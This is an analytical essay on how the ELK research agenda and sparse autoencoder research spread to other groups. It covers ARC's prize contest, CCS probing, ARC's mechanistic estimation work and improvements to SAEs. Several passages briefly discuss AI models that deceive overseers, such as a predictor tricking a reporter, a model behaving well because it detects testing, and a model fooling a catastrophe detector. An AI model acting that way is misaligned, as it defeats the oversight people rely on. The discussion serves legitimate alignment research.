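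- Another idea was to let the predictor hand some of its work to an AI that reasons in human terms, so that accurate translation would save effort, but the predictor could invent a scene that tricks this helper into doing unrelated calculations.

Some of these replies are much stronger than others. ARC admitted that its answer to the compression idea might not be computationally feasible, and that compression "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". In most research that would be an encouraging result, but under ARC's worst-case rule the proposal still counted as broken.

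Another entrant disputed the reply to his proposal, which had received an honourable mention. He argued in the comments on the results that steganography did not break it. After several exchanges, the ARC researcher answering him realised he had been discussing a different submission by the same person. The researcher agreed that the correct proposal looked more promising than the versions steganography could defeat, and tentatively raised a different kind of objection. Arguments like these are easier to check than most research judgements, but they are not proofs, and ARC had nearly two hundred proposals to review.

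### Were the ideas new?

ARC reported that several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, and that the number and quality of submissions surprised it. However, most submissions explored approaches ARC had also considered, and it wrote that "we underestimated how much convergence there would be amongst different proposals".

ARC's list of prizewinners contains 29 credits, some for individuals and some for teams, and 16 of them are for the same kind of proposal, a reporter that is useful to another AI. The count is approximate because ARC was inconsistent about listing people who had entered several proposals. ARC also grouped proposals by the counterexample that broke them, which makes the convergence look stronger than grouping by mechanism would. For example, predicting the predictor's activations and guarding sensors against tampering are fairly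 different tasks, but ARC counted both as ways for a reporter to be useful to another AI.

One explanation is that outsiders lacked something that ARC's researchers had. If so, people close to ARC should have done better than strangers, or at least proposed something different. Some of the winners were close to ARC. Karnofsky was on its board, and both he and Carl Shulman had discussed the ELK report with its authors. Barnes had worked with Christiano on debate. Karnofsky and Shulman both proposed a reporter useful to another AI, as did 14 other entrants or teams. Barnes and Thomas reached the same idea as Shiller and Patel. These are only a few people, but knowing ARC's researchers doesn't seem to have led them to unusual ideas.

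Experience seemed to save time. An ARC researcher guessed that many existing alignment researchers could produce a proposal in under an hour. He thought it would be a good sign if someone with a technical degree and no background in alignment could do so in about 30 hours. Karnofsky, who has almost no formal technical education but had talked with Christiano a lot, put his own total at 20 to 30 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report but didn't work at ARC, could talk to Christiano often, yet she gave herself only about even odds of winning $5,000 after 20 hours of work from the finished text.

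*Predict hypothetical sensors*, a strategy that relies on what extra sensors would have shown, also had supporters with very different backgrounds. In the comments on ARC's announcement, someone who had won an early award after about a month on LessWrong defended it at length. Rohin Shah, an experienced alignment researcher, had also suggested it. He said coming up with it took him an hour once he knew the report well, and that he had not felt he was using his background much during that hour.

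The weaker entries fit the first explanation better. Many people proposed using AI assistants or debate to help humans produce better labels, though the ELK report had assumed the best case for both. Others suggested adding sensors, which the report had set aside near the beginning. Most of what these entrants had missed was written down. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, warned that the report was extremely dense and most people would spend over half their time trying to understand the rules.

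The other explanation is that the problem as written led everyone to the same ideas. ARC had published its own attempts as worked examples, along with its advice about where to look, and some of the prizewinning proposals closely resemble those examples. For instance, the penalty on using too many activations extends the ELK report's penalty on using "downstream" parts of the predictor, the parts nearest the final footage. Karnofsky thought the examples made the contest approachable, since it is easier to do something after seeing it done a few times, but they probably also made it harder to come up with different ideas.

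Entrants also influenced one another. Early proposals were public, and people in Berkeley discussed their ideas over meals and at weekend retreats. David Dalrymple thought he would have been about half as likely to reach his prizewinning idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and asked ARC to share the money accordingly. The 16 credits for one idea therefore can't be counted as independent discoveries. A contest that gave some entrants the problem without ARC's examples, and kept them apart, would have separated the effect of ARC's text from the effect of the problem.

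The second explanation seems better on the available evidence. The result is consistent with local taste but is weak support for it. Working from a document for about six weeks, often in their spare time, outsiders reconstructed much of what ARC's own researchers had thought of. If those researchers had a special sense for promising strategies, the document conveyed a good part of it. The outsiders mostly failed to go beyond ARC's ideas, but ARC had not yet done so either.

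The contest is therefore a better test of whether people can take up an agenda than of whether their doing so is worth much. A funder who paid an average entrant to search for strategies would mostly have got competent repetition. Even repetition has some value when nobody knows how hard a problem is. In April 2022 Mark Xu of ARC wrote that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a solution by "simple trick", and he put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three. The failure of so many proposals to provide such a trick is further evidence against one.

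The contest was less likely to bring in doubts about whether ELK was the right problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) quotes at length one such doubt, which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised outside the contest. He expects an AI's abilities to improve suddenly at some point and its concepts to change with them, so that a reporter trained earlier could no longer interpret them. If he is right, a proposal could survive every counterexample on ARC's list and still fail when people most need it. ARC's prize terms left some room for doubts like this, but throughout its instructions and examples ARC invited people to work on the problem as it had posed it, and nearly everyone did.

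### Did the contest find people?

The contest had aims besides finding new ideas. ARC told entrants that a major purpose was to support people in "understanding the problem well enough to start contributing". Karnofsky wrote that the contest "exists mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC". According to Astral Codex Ten, winners could expect a trip to California to meet one another and a chance at a job. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

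If the prize was meant for recruitment, it matters much less that entrants' ideas converged. An employer who sets a test wants to see how candidates think, and an applicant who independently reaches an idea the employer already had is doing well. Recruitment also makes better sense of the modest awards and of ARC's paying for ideas it had already considered.

Hoagy Cunningham won a prize for proposing a reporter useful to another AI, an idea that many others also had. Within two years he had also taken up Sharkey's work on SAEs, and he helped produce some of the most influential research in that area. The large difference between his results on the two agendas fits the view that the task and its feedback matter more than who does the work. But this is one case, and he had more time and experience when he worked on SAEs.

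The prize also affected people who didn't win it. One entrant persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on ELK with him. She stayed to train in technical safety work and later became a research resident at Anthropic. He guessed that at least a hundred people, and quite plausibly five hundred, had engaged with the problem. Another participant wrote in a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that they had spent a lot of time on approaches that seemed to lead nowhere, but had learned a few basics of modern machine learning.

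It is unclear how much of this was due to the contest. Barnes, Shulman and Karnofsky were already thinking about AI risk, so they weren't discovered through the prize. Someone willing to spend thirty unpaid hours on a dense report may have been likely to end up in alignment research anyway. The friend who moved to Berkeley is a more convincing example, because the entrant who invited her thought the contest had sped up her entry into the field considerably, though he wasn't sure whether she would otherwise have come later or not at all.

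## Whether later ELK research kept to the original problem

After the prize, researchers outside ARC began running ELK experiments on real language models, which the contest had never required. ARC turned to mathematics, particularly to estimating how a network will behave without running it. Both lines of work moved away from the question in the 2021 report, and ARC moved at least as far as the outsiders did.

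### Looking for truth without labels

A reporter trained on human labels may learn to copy human mistakes, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other things inside a language model are likely to share, and that searching for this structure might therefore find the model's latent knowledge.

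Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two statements from it, one answering yes and one answering no. The language model reads both, and a linear probe turns the activations for each into a probability that the statement is true. Call these $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss small, on average over all the questions:

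$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes a probe that answers 0.5 to everything, which would be consistent but useless. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

A probe could also get a perfect score by detecting which statements end in "yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement's activation, and do the same for the "no" statements.

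CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five language models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The test closest to ELK put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to induce more wrong answers. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So CCS could still find right answers when the model was giving wrong ones, but the evidence for this comes from one model, because the misleading prefix had little effect on most of the others. CCS also doesn't identify which of its two groups of answers is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, though they describe a way to choose without labels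 in principle.

CCS would have failed quickly in ARC's contest. Someone who believes the diamond is safe also believes that "the diamond is gone" is false, so a human simulator's answers are as consistent as a direct translator's, and the loss can't distinguish them. Burns and colleagues hypothesized that real language models contain few such alternatives to the truth. That is sensible to test, but it concerns typical models rather than ARC's worst case.

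### What the probes had found

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested the bet in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). The paper first proves that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and ignoring which answer is true. If the number is even, the probe gives the "yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "no" statement 0, and if it is odd, the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to one and the probe is always certain, so the loss is exactly zero. A second theorem shows that, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe has a counterpart with the same loss that gives any chosen set of answers.

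Neither theorem shows that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. Experiments are needed to discover which probe CCS finds, because that depends on what is easiest to pick out of the activations.

In the simplest experiment, the model read film reviews and the probe was supposed to detect whether each one was positive. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the instructions. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, chance level. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to detect which word had been added, some with 100% accuracy. The added words also distracted two standard methods that do not use logical consistency. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most.

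The next experiment replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. In a subtler version, the model had to classify texts by topic, and the prompt said that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. The other methods mostly gave the right answer.

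Alice plays nearly the same role as the human observer in ELK. A capable model can work out what someone else believes, and a method that looks for consistency may pick up that belief. The experiments don't fully prove this because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probes in the first Alice experiment may only have been detecting whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" matched. They also found that a model trained to follow instructions gave a similarly clear result only after they repeated Alice's opinion emphatically.

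The consistency idea turned out to contribute little. CCS and PCA agreed on more questions than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Earlier in 2023, Scott Emmons had noticed that a method based on PCA did about 97–98% as well as CCS in the results Burns and colleagues had published. Huben had suggested in December 2022, the month the CCS paper came out, that a model able to play many roles might have many truth-like features.

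This correction was quick by the standards of alignment research and came from several sources. Some of the critics had ties to ARC's contest. Vikrant Varma had won a prize in it with two colleagues, and Rohin Shah, another co-author, had suggested one of the strategies that entrants discussed. They also thanked Christiano for comments or conversations. People who had spent weeks on the human simulator were well placed to recognise it in Alice. But Emmons needed only the published figures, so anyone who looked at them closely could have made at least part of the correction.

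Burns's reply to some of this is that even if a model contains several truth-like features, there may be few enough to list, and someone could then pick out the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of various political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet.

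Later papers tried to repair CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two statements, their wording, and then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. A better way of removing distractions would deal with irrelevant words such as "banana", but it would help much less with Alice, because her beliefs about the world have the same logical structure as the model's.

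### The trouble with testbeds

In all of these experiments, an ordinary probe trained on correct labels worked well. This simple method beats CCS at reading facts out of current models on subjects where people know the answers, but ELK was about subjects where they don't. Farquhar and colleagues add that the labels would need to record what the model knows rather than what people know, and that no well-defined procedure exists for establishing what the model knows.

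They ended by asking for empirical testbeds for eliciting latent knowledge. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) appeared the same month. Good testbeds would let researchers compare methods and catch a probe that had learned about sheds instead of what the model knows. But an experimenter has to know the right answer to score a method, so the usual approach is to hide the answer from the method, or from someone playing the overseer, and see whether the method recovers it.

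Success on such a test is evidence about models that store knowledge in roughly the way the test model does. ARC's counterexamples mostly concern a predictor that represents the world in a far less familiar way. Nobody knows how to build such a predictor deliberately, and even if somebody did, scoring a method on it would raise the labelling problem again.

### ARC turns to explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a different plan for the cases that nobody can label. In 2022 it released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, about an open problem that it called "central to our approach" to ELK. The problem is connected to ELK through mechanistic anomaly detection, which Mark Xu discussed at length in an interview with Filan (2023).

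In the SmartVault, this would mean asking why the footage looks good instead of asking a reporter whether the diamond is safe. During training, the footage looks good because the diamond is there. If it later looks good for some other reason, the system raises an alarm. This avoids having to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, but it requires a formal account of what counts as the reason for a network's behaviour. A full proof is infeasible for a network that large, so ARC instead uses heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them.

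*Competing with sampling*, a 2025 progress report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a detector that labels a model's output catastrophic if three conditions all hold, each of which holds one time in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is $10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$. Estimating this by running the model on random inputs would take about $10^{18}$ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total. If someone then notices that the first two conditions always hold together, the estimate rises to $10^{-12}$, a million times higher. In ARC's terms, that observation is part of an explanation because it points to structure in the system that changes the estimate.

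ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs, out of $2^n$ possible ones, and a rough analysis of its structure predicts an average of 0. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further information would put it at $100/2^n$, because it would keep the prediction of 0 for every other input. This is unreasonable for most purposes, but it makes sense for a model that may behave well in tests because it detects that it is being tested. ARC had the same distrust of good test results when it considered a reporter that gets every training question right.

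In 2025 ARC turned the idea into a target, the matching sampling principle. For any network with parameters $\theta$, there should be a short explanation $\pi$ that lets an estimator $G$ do at least as well as random sampling, using about the same amount of computation:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

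Here $M_\theta(c,x)$ is the network's output on an input with two parts, and the right-hand side is the error expected from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. If there were only one number to estimate, the explanation could just contain that number. Because the context $c$ is random, the explanation has to describe the network well enough to give estimates for many values of $c$.

By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had met this standard for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with random weights. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents an algorithm that estimates the distribution of activations in each layer from that in the layer before, without running the network. For four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm outperformed sampling over a very wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases matching its accuracy with less than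 a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times too small for sampling to detect, with an error under 30%. It often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had tried to optimise it for hardware.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no knowledge to elicit. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, following a network through training, to be much harder. Random networks are also less realistic than the models ARC studied earlier. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC had previously studied rare outputs in more complicated models, where methods that used the model's internals beat naive sampling.

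### ARC without Christiano

Christiano was not leading ARC for much of this work. He became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, and MATS's *Paul Christiano*, a profile written while he was in government, says he "previously ran" ARC. The OpenAI Foundation describes his government work as spanning two administrations, so he had started by January 2025 at the latest. MATS's *Jacob Hilton* records that Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, was ARC's executive director during that time.

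Hilton, who would later run the Alignment Research Center, was also on its list of 2022 prizewinners. The center probably didn't discover him through the contest, though, because he had worked at OpenAI on learning from human feedback, one of Christiano's main subjects there. That makes him closer to a trained colleague than to a stranger who had read the report.

Eric Neyman, who wrote *Competing with sampling*, called ARC's conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 the fastest he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. He was recruiting in the same post, which gave him a reason to sound optimistic. But he explained that ARC had previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress", and that it could now check by experiment or proof whether an estimate beat sampling. The work on random networks supports his explanation. ARC published the basic algorithm in 2022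 but found the refinements that made it beat sampling only after making that its goal.

This is the best evidence in the ELK case for the view that feedback determines whether an agenda stays productive. The researchers had much of the same background before and after the change, but they did better once they could tell quickly whether they were succeeding. It is weaker evidence that the agenda no longer needed its originators, because Christiano co-authored the work on random networks and may have helped to choose the new goal. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an outside review of the field, also lists Xu among the people working on the agenda and gives the total effort as one to ten full-time researchers.

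The new problems seem easier for outsiders to take up. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by Mike Winer, who came from physics, calls the search for estimators "extremely parallelizable" and well suited to academics who each know one family of functions. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is by a visitor Winer invited, who had long known ARC only by its reputation for being unusually abstract. ARC has also launched a second public contest, to improve its algorithms for random networks. Entrants should depend far less on ARC's judgement than in 2022, because measuring an estimate's error is easier than deciding whether a counterexample is too pessimistic.

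David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubted the agenda. He argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that anyone explaining a model with a limited budget must choose which parts of its behaviour to spend it on, that nothing interesting can be explained without solving this allocation problem, and that nobody knows how to solve it. A later reply on the post says the plan has since become much more concrete and no longer seems to need a solution to that problem. It also concedes that ARC "didn't really have a clear view in 2025", a less favourable account of the year than Neyman's.

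Christiano came back as executive director in 2026, with Hilton staying on as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC* he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He adds that the bet is now specific enough that, if it is wrong, they have a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He evidently thought his successors' work was worth returning to and would go better with him there. He still divides his attention, advising NIST one day a week, and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported in September that he was joining OpenAI's board as well.

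### Worst case or typical case

The experiments on language models addressed an easier question than ARC's. They tested whether a method works on existing models, for questions whose answers people know. CCS did fairly well on these tests, but not for the reason its designers gave. The critics who showed this reasoned more like ARC than the designers did. Their first theorem closely resembles a move in ARC's game, since it describes a bad probe that satisfies the training objective.

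ARC's own record is harder to judge. The matching sampling principle still concerns the worst case in one respect, because it is supposed to hold for every setting of a network's parameters, but the results so far are mostly averages over random settings. Winer describes a plan to close this gap by treating a trained network as a typical draw from a more structured distribution, and says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. Obfuscation is also a known obstacle. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. Analysing the finished weights of a network scrambled this way would not work, so ARC intends to watch the structure form during training.

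ARC has also put aside the part of the problem that most resembles ELK. *Competing with sampling* considers training a model against a catastrophe detector and names two major difficulties: catastrophes may be too rare to find by sampling, and a model smarter than the detector may fool it. The second difficulty is the same as in the SmartVault example, with the detector in place of the person watching the camera, and Neyman leaves it mostly out of scope. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which was supposed to handle such cases, is "mostly on the back burner". Winer writes that he can't begin to say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

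A reasonable defence of working on explanations first is that nobody can detect that a network is doing something for the wrong reason until somebody can explain why it does it. This makes drift away from the 2021 question poor evidence that adopters lacked the originators' research taste. ARC drifted too, openly and with Christiano's later approval, and both groups ended up on problems where they could check their answers.

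Many researchers would say the easier question was always the more useful one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has always admitted that its method may "completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". In the comments on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, one critic liked ARC's ideas but asked for a less ambitious version that would work with other interpretability research. The respondent called this probably the best critique the agenda had received.

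Christiano himself gives the strongest numbers for this position. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In the remaining 70–80% of cases, methods that work on ordinary models could be enough if developers applied them well, though he thinks it fairly likely that they won't. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. A commenter disagreed, saying that no alignment technique now in use has a real chance of scaling further.

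If Christiano's odds are about right, most researchers should work on typical models, and those who turned ELK into experiments chose well even though they changed the problem. His odds don't help anyone decide when to stop trusting a particular probe.

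## Whether other groups improved sparse autoencoders

Groups that took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had two standard scores almost from the start and could compute both automatically on any model they could run, whereas groups that took up ELK had no agreed way to score a method. Within about nine months of the October 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind had roughly halved the number of active latents an SAE needs for a given accuracy, and a team at OpenAI had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

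### How an SAE learns

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the activations $x$ of the network under study and gives each latent a strength:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a latent can be completely off. The decoder turns these strengths into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ through the weighted sum of directions given earlier, in which $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the fixed offset and each direction has length one. Training looks for weights that make the following loss small on average:

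$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' strengths. Researchers would rather limit the number of active latents, called L0, but a count changes only in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training, so they penalize the sum of the strengths instead. A higher $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse.

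Suppose the activations have only two dimensions, and an SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network produces the activation (3, 4). The first two latents can reproduce it together at strengths 3 and 4, and the third can do so alone at strength 5. Both reconstructions are perfect, so with $\lambda = 1$ the losses are 7 and 5, and training favours the single latent, as the penalty is meant to ensure.

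But training pushes the third latent's strength below 5. At strength $s$ its loss is $(5 - s)^2 + s$, which is lowest at $s = 4.5$, where the error is 0.25 and the penalty 4.5. The SAE's reconstruction therefore becomes (2.7, 3.6), which is less accurate but uses just as many latents. This effect, called shrinkage, harms weak latents most. With the same penalty, a latent active on its own falls to 0.5 if its strength should be 1, and to 0 if its strength should be 0.4.

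### What the 2023 papers showed

Bricken and colleagues focused mostly on an SAE with 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron in the layer they studied. To see how much it captured, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the language model became at predicting text. They reported the result as loss recovered, which is 0% if the reconstruction is no better than deleting the layer's activations and 100% if the model predicts text as well as before. The SAE recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%.

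They trusted human judgement more than any such number. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated samples from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score for neurons was 0, which meant he couldn't even guess what the neuron represented. The median for latents was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the latent was active and 98% of those where it was strongly active.

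Huben and colleagues worked on two small open models and automated the rating. A language model read examples of text that activated a latent, wrote a description, and used the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In early layers, latents scored far better than neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. Scores also varied a lot between latents, with the first five in one layer ranging from −0.11 to 0.57.

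SAEs still needed work. They had shrinkage problems, and some of their latents were dead, meaning they never became active. This was true of 168 of Anthropic's 4,096 latents. Nobody knew whether the method would work on a large model.

### Three ways to prevent shrinkage

Lee Sharkey, an originator whose team at Conjecture had posted the 2022 interim report, helped to identify shrinkage as a problem. In February 2024 he and a co-author drew attention to it and proposed correcting it by fine-tuning the SAE after training. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues on the DeepMind team wanted to prevent it during training. Their paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), points out that the encoder both determines which latents are on and estimates how strong they are. Only the first task needs a penalty. Their gated SAE does the two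 tasks with separate calculations and penalises only the one that switches latents on. In the example above, it could switch on the third latent and still estimate its strength as 5.

Training a gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation, so the team gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs still needed about half as many active latents for similar reconstruction quality, and the shrinkage was gone. The team also corrected the latents' strengths in an ordinary SAE without changing their directions, but this gave only a small part of the improvement. Most of it came from learning better directions, not from fixing the shrinkage.

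At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty altogether. Their TopK method, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ strongest latents for each token (a word or part of a word) and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the researcher chooses L0 directly instead of adjusting $\lambda$ to reach it. To test for shrinkage, they took trained SAEs, kept the same latents active, and looked for the strengths that would reconstruct the activations best. These were higher on average than the SAE's own strengths for ordinary SAEs, but not for TopK SAEs. On GPT-2 small, TopK clearly beat ordinary SAEs and did about as well as gated ones. Its disadvantage is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, however complicated the text, which Gao and colleagues thought was probably not ideal.

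The DeepMind team's next design, from July 2024, lets the number vary. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) gave each latent its own threshold. Suppose the encoder computes 5 for a latent when its concept is present and up to 1 when it is absent. ReLU lets the 1 through as a false alarm. Subtracting 1 from every value removes the false alarm but also reduces the 5 to 4. With a threshold of 1.5, their activation function, JumpReLU, sets the 1 to zero and leaves the 5 unchanged.

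The threshold is hard to learn because a tiny change to it usually has no effect on any particular example, which makes the gradient zero. The change does affect the average over all possible activations, because some always lie near the threshold. The team estimated this average effect from those activations and trained on the estimate. It could then penalise the number of active latents directly instead of using L1 as a substitute.

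On Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately than gated SAEs at every level of sparsity, and as well as TopK or slightly better. It also had a few more latents that were active on over a tenth of all tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. An SAE with 131,000 latents had fewer than 80 of them.

### From one layer to GPT-4

Over the same period, Anthropic concentrated on training larger SAEs. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) reported SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs still used ReLU and a slightly modified L1 penalty. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden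 Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

About 2% of the latents were dead in Anthropic's smallest SAE, 35% in the next and 65% in the largest. Gao and colleagues, whose paper followed a month later, found that up to 90% of the latents in their own SAEs were dead when they did nothing to prevent it. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and trained the dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones had missed. With these changes, only 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead. That leaves almost 15 million working latents out of 16 million, compared with about 12 million out of 34 million in Anthropic's largest. The two SAEs were trained on different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that Anthropic wasted a good deal of computing power on dead latents, a problem that an adopter solved within weeks.

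OpenAI's team released its code along with SAEs for GPT-2 small, and DeepMind released Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Other researchers soon used the new designs. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied TopK to numerical summaries of astronomy and computer science papers. As in OpenAI's work, the error fell steadily as the number of latents grew, although slowly. The fitted curves imply that doubling the number of latents cuts the error by 8 to 9%. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) used JumpReLU SAEs to study how models store facts, and *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (March 2026) still built on SAE latents.

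### How close the adopters were to the originators

None of the main advances came from people with no connection to the originators. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-wrote three papers with Chris Olah and others at Anthropic in 2021 and 2022. In October 2023, the month Anthropic's SAE paper appeared, he posted an open-source replication with commentary. On the scale of originator presence, his team counts as adopters who used to work with an originator. But he may have had little to do with the key idea behind gated SAEs. The paper's contribution statement credits Senthooran Rajamanoharan with the design, which was inspired by discussions with a colleague, Lewis Smith, and lists Nanda as an editor and adviser.

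OpenAI's team had similar ties. Team member Gabriel Goh had written an influential interpretability paper with Olah in 2020. Gao and colleagues thank Trenton Bricken, Olah, Sharkey, Nanda and Hoagy Cunningham for discussions, and Bricken also for comments on a draft. The team could evidently ask almost any originator a question, though the acknowledgments don't show how much these discussions contributed.

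Some outside researchers also went on to work with the originators. Cunningham, first author of the independent 2023 paper, co-wrote Anthropic's scaling paper eight months later. So did Callum McDougall, whose open-source viewer the DeepMind team had used to inspect latents. Five names on ARC's list of ELK contest prizewinners also appear in the SAE literature: Cunningham, Jermyn, Sam Marks, Nicholas Schiefer and Vikrant Varma. The field is so small that nearly everyone with the resources to train SAEs on a large model had some tie to the originators.

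But Anthropic's team wrote up much of the know-how that usually stays inside a group. Bricken and colleagues included an appendix of advice on training SAEs, and the team later published monthly updates on small experiments and half-tested tricks.

In a 2024 progress report modelled on Anthropic's updates, Google DeepMind describes testing "ghost grads", Anthropic's new method for reviving dead latents. Ghost grads did worse than the older method of periodically resetting dead latents. Scaling them by the share of latents that were dead made them competitive, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch. The team adopted one of several other suggestions in a later Anthropic update.

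Anthropic's ideas were sometimes better than the adopters' own. The first gated SAEs needed the periodic resets, but when Rajamanoharan and colleagues retrained them for the JumpReLU paper with Anthropic's revised L1 penalty, the resets were no longer necessary. Cunningham and Tom Conerly at Anthropic evaluated OpenAI's TopK design, and by the middle of 2024 it was hard to tell which groups were adopting the others' work.

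### Why the scores improved so quickly

The best explanation is that the scores were easy to compute and everyone used the same ones. Google DeepMind called L0 and loss recovered "cheap metrics". Both teams that adopted the method also used Anthropic's design as the baseline, so a group could tell immediately whether a change was an improvement, and another group could check the result.

Several people found nearly the same solution independently. Glen Taggart proposed a threshold much like JumpReLU's while the DeepMind team was working on gated SAEs, and the team wrote that his result made it more confident in its own result. The shared idea produced a gain that anyone could measure, unlike the idea that ELK entrants had converged on, which ARC could break.

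The solutions also relied on existing tools. Gao and colleagues note that a statistician had described the shrinking effect of L1 penalties in 1996 and that TopK autoencoders date from 2013. JumpReLU comes from a 2019 paper on defending image classifiers and other networks against attack. *Position* (2025) recounts that early SAEs had found edges in images long before anyone applied them to language models. People who knew this literature could improve SAEs without any special insight into Anthropic's agenda, because they mainly needed a clear statement of what was wrong.

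Talent and money surely helped, since these were strong teams at rich companies. Only OpenAI's staff could have trained an SAE on GPT-4's activations. But money better explains the size of that SAE than why three designs beat the original at the same size.

Human ratings of the latents improved much less than the automated scores did. In the gated SAE paper, members of the team and their colleagues rated 342 latents without knowing which type of SAE each came from, giving 2 points for interpretable, 1 for maybe and 0 for no. Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The team had claimed only that the new latents were about as interpretable as the old ones. Reconstructing activations more accurately without making the latents less interpretable is a real gain, but few people wanted SAEs for their reconstructions.

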